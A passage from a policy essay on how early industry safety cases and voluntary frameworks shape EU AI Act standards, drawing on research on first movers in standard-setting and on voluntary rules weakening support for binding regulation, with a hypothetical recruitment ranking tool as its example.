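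For risk management and trustworthiness, by contrast, JTC 21 declined to develop standards jointly with ISO and IEC because of the European context. Under a proposal published by BSI, work on the risk management standard would start by comparing Article 9 with the existing texts, including ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, and then fill the gaps. The earlier standards thus helped define the work even where the committee did not adopt them.

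The final rules are more likely to include the terms, log formats and test procedures from the ranking tool provider's early safety case than its definition of acceptable risk. Two organisations can agree on how to record an error while disagreeing about whose interests it harms.

### Research on moving first

In *Setting International Standards* (2003), political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe argue that companies that get involved early in writing international standards can set the agenda, while latecomers often have to pay to change their products. They expanded the argument in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), using surveys of companies in the United States and Europe.

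Their explanation depends on institutions as well as timing. European countries typically have a single national standards body that feeds into ISO and IEC, so companies there hear about new proposals early and can agree on a position. American standard-setting is split among many competing organisations, so an American company with excellent technology could still learn about an international proposal too late to influence it.

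Büthe and Mattli describe an advantage that comes from timely information and effective participation, not simply from publishing first. A provider that puts its safety case on its website and waits for the committee to find it would not gain that advantage. ISO/IEC 42001 came out almost three years before the Commission cited EN 18286, but this did not give it legal effect in the EU.

The surveys are also limited as evidence for AI because they rely on managers' accounts of their own influence and mostly concern traditional product standards. A company that failed to change a technical specification for machinery may have lost money, but the dispute was seldom about fundamental rights. The Commission also reviews standards before citing them, a barrier that an early mover at ISO does not face.

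### When voluntary rules reduce support for binding ones

Companies can also influence law by making it seem less necessary. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) tests this with experiments on environmental policy. The researchers presented voters, environmental activists and government officials with situations in which companies had or had not adopted voluntary limits, then compared support for government regulation.

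Even fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This is good evidence for a causal effect on attitudes, because the researchers controlled what people were told about the companies. The study also included officials, which makes it more relevant to policy than a survey of the public alone.

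The study does not directly show that voluntary programmes change laws. Support in an experiment is only indirect evidence of how a legislature would vote, because lobbying, elections and accidents also influence legislation. The study also concerns the environment, and people may think differently about AI, especially if they consider its risks more extreme or trust the companies less.

The history of frontier AI fits the finding only partly. California and New York both passed laws after the companies had published their frameworks, so voluntary action did not prevent binding rules. But both laws were milder than earlier proposals, as might be expected after modest voluntary programmes. Incomplete participation may have weakened the effect. California's legislators cited developers whose reporting fell short, and companies that refuse to take part, as Meta did with the EU code, make it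 harder to argue that the industry can regulate itself.

A safety case from a company that sincerely wants strict rules could show that a demanding requirement is practical, but it could also reassure people enough that they stop asking for one. The company can reduce the second effect by stating publicly which of its practices it thinks the law should require and which competitors' systems its safety case does not cover.

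### Learning from practice without handing over the rules

The strongest reason to welcome early safety cases is that they give standards committees examples to work from. A committee that writes a bias test nobody has tried may require data that providers cannot collect, or miss faults that a week of testing would reveal.

Industry groups want the committee to draw heavily on existing practice. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, by the German digital industry association Bitkom, recommends relying on it "wherever possible" to avoid inconsistencies and keep European rules aligned with those elsewhere. This could save companies work and speed up the standards. But existing practice reflects what companies found useful or affordable, which may differ from what affected people need, as the gaps in ISO/IEC 42001 show.

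Bitkom also asked for a 24-month extension of the high-risk deadlines. Legislators later granted a shorter one, but this does not show that Bitkom caused it, because the late standards gave many others a reason to seek a delay.

The same proposal can teach regulators something useful and tilt the rules in favor of incumbents. Suppose a large recruitment company recommends that every provider test its own ranking tool on 10,000 qualified applicants in each of four groups. At the same pace of review, this test would take about 6,700 hours, compared with 257 for the small provider's test. The large company may already have the data, and it could sincerely say that its test is more rigorous.

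The committee should ask what the extra cases are for. A test with no errors in 10,000 cases would support a limit of about 0.03%, far below the illustrative 2%. The small provider's test is enough if the purpose is only to show that wrongful rejections stay below 2%. Detecting small differences between groups may justify a much larger sample, in which case the committee could look for a way to let small companies pool their data.

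Capture can also make a rule too weak. An incumbent might propose overall accuracy as the main measure because its product scores well on it, even though the product performs badly for applicants with foreign work histories. Small competitors might support the proposal because it would save them money too. A balance between large and small companies is therefore not enough to protect applicants, who need someone involved in writing the rule whose interests differ from those of all the providers.

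Industry evidence is most useful on matters such as whether a test works, what it costs and which faults it misses. Companies have much less authority on how many wrongful rejections applicants should tolerate. A committee could accept a company's test method but reject its proposed limit on wrongful rejections, and it should ask for failed tests and raw results as well as the safety case. The ranking tool's provider could make a small but useful contribution by reporting that its paired-application tests missed CVs the tool could not read.

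Both learning and capture would be easier to detect if each proposal were published with the proposer's employer, the evidence and the committee's reason for accepting or rejecting it. Companies may object that their test data are confidential, and applicants' data certainly should be, but most proposals could still include a summary of the method and results. Without these records, the provider could find its own test in the final bias standard and be unable to tell whether the committee had adopted it because of its comment.
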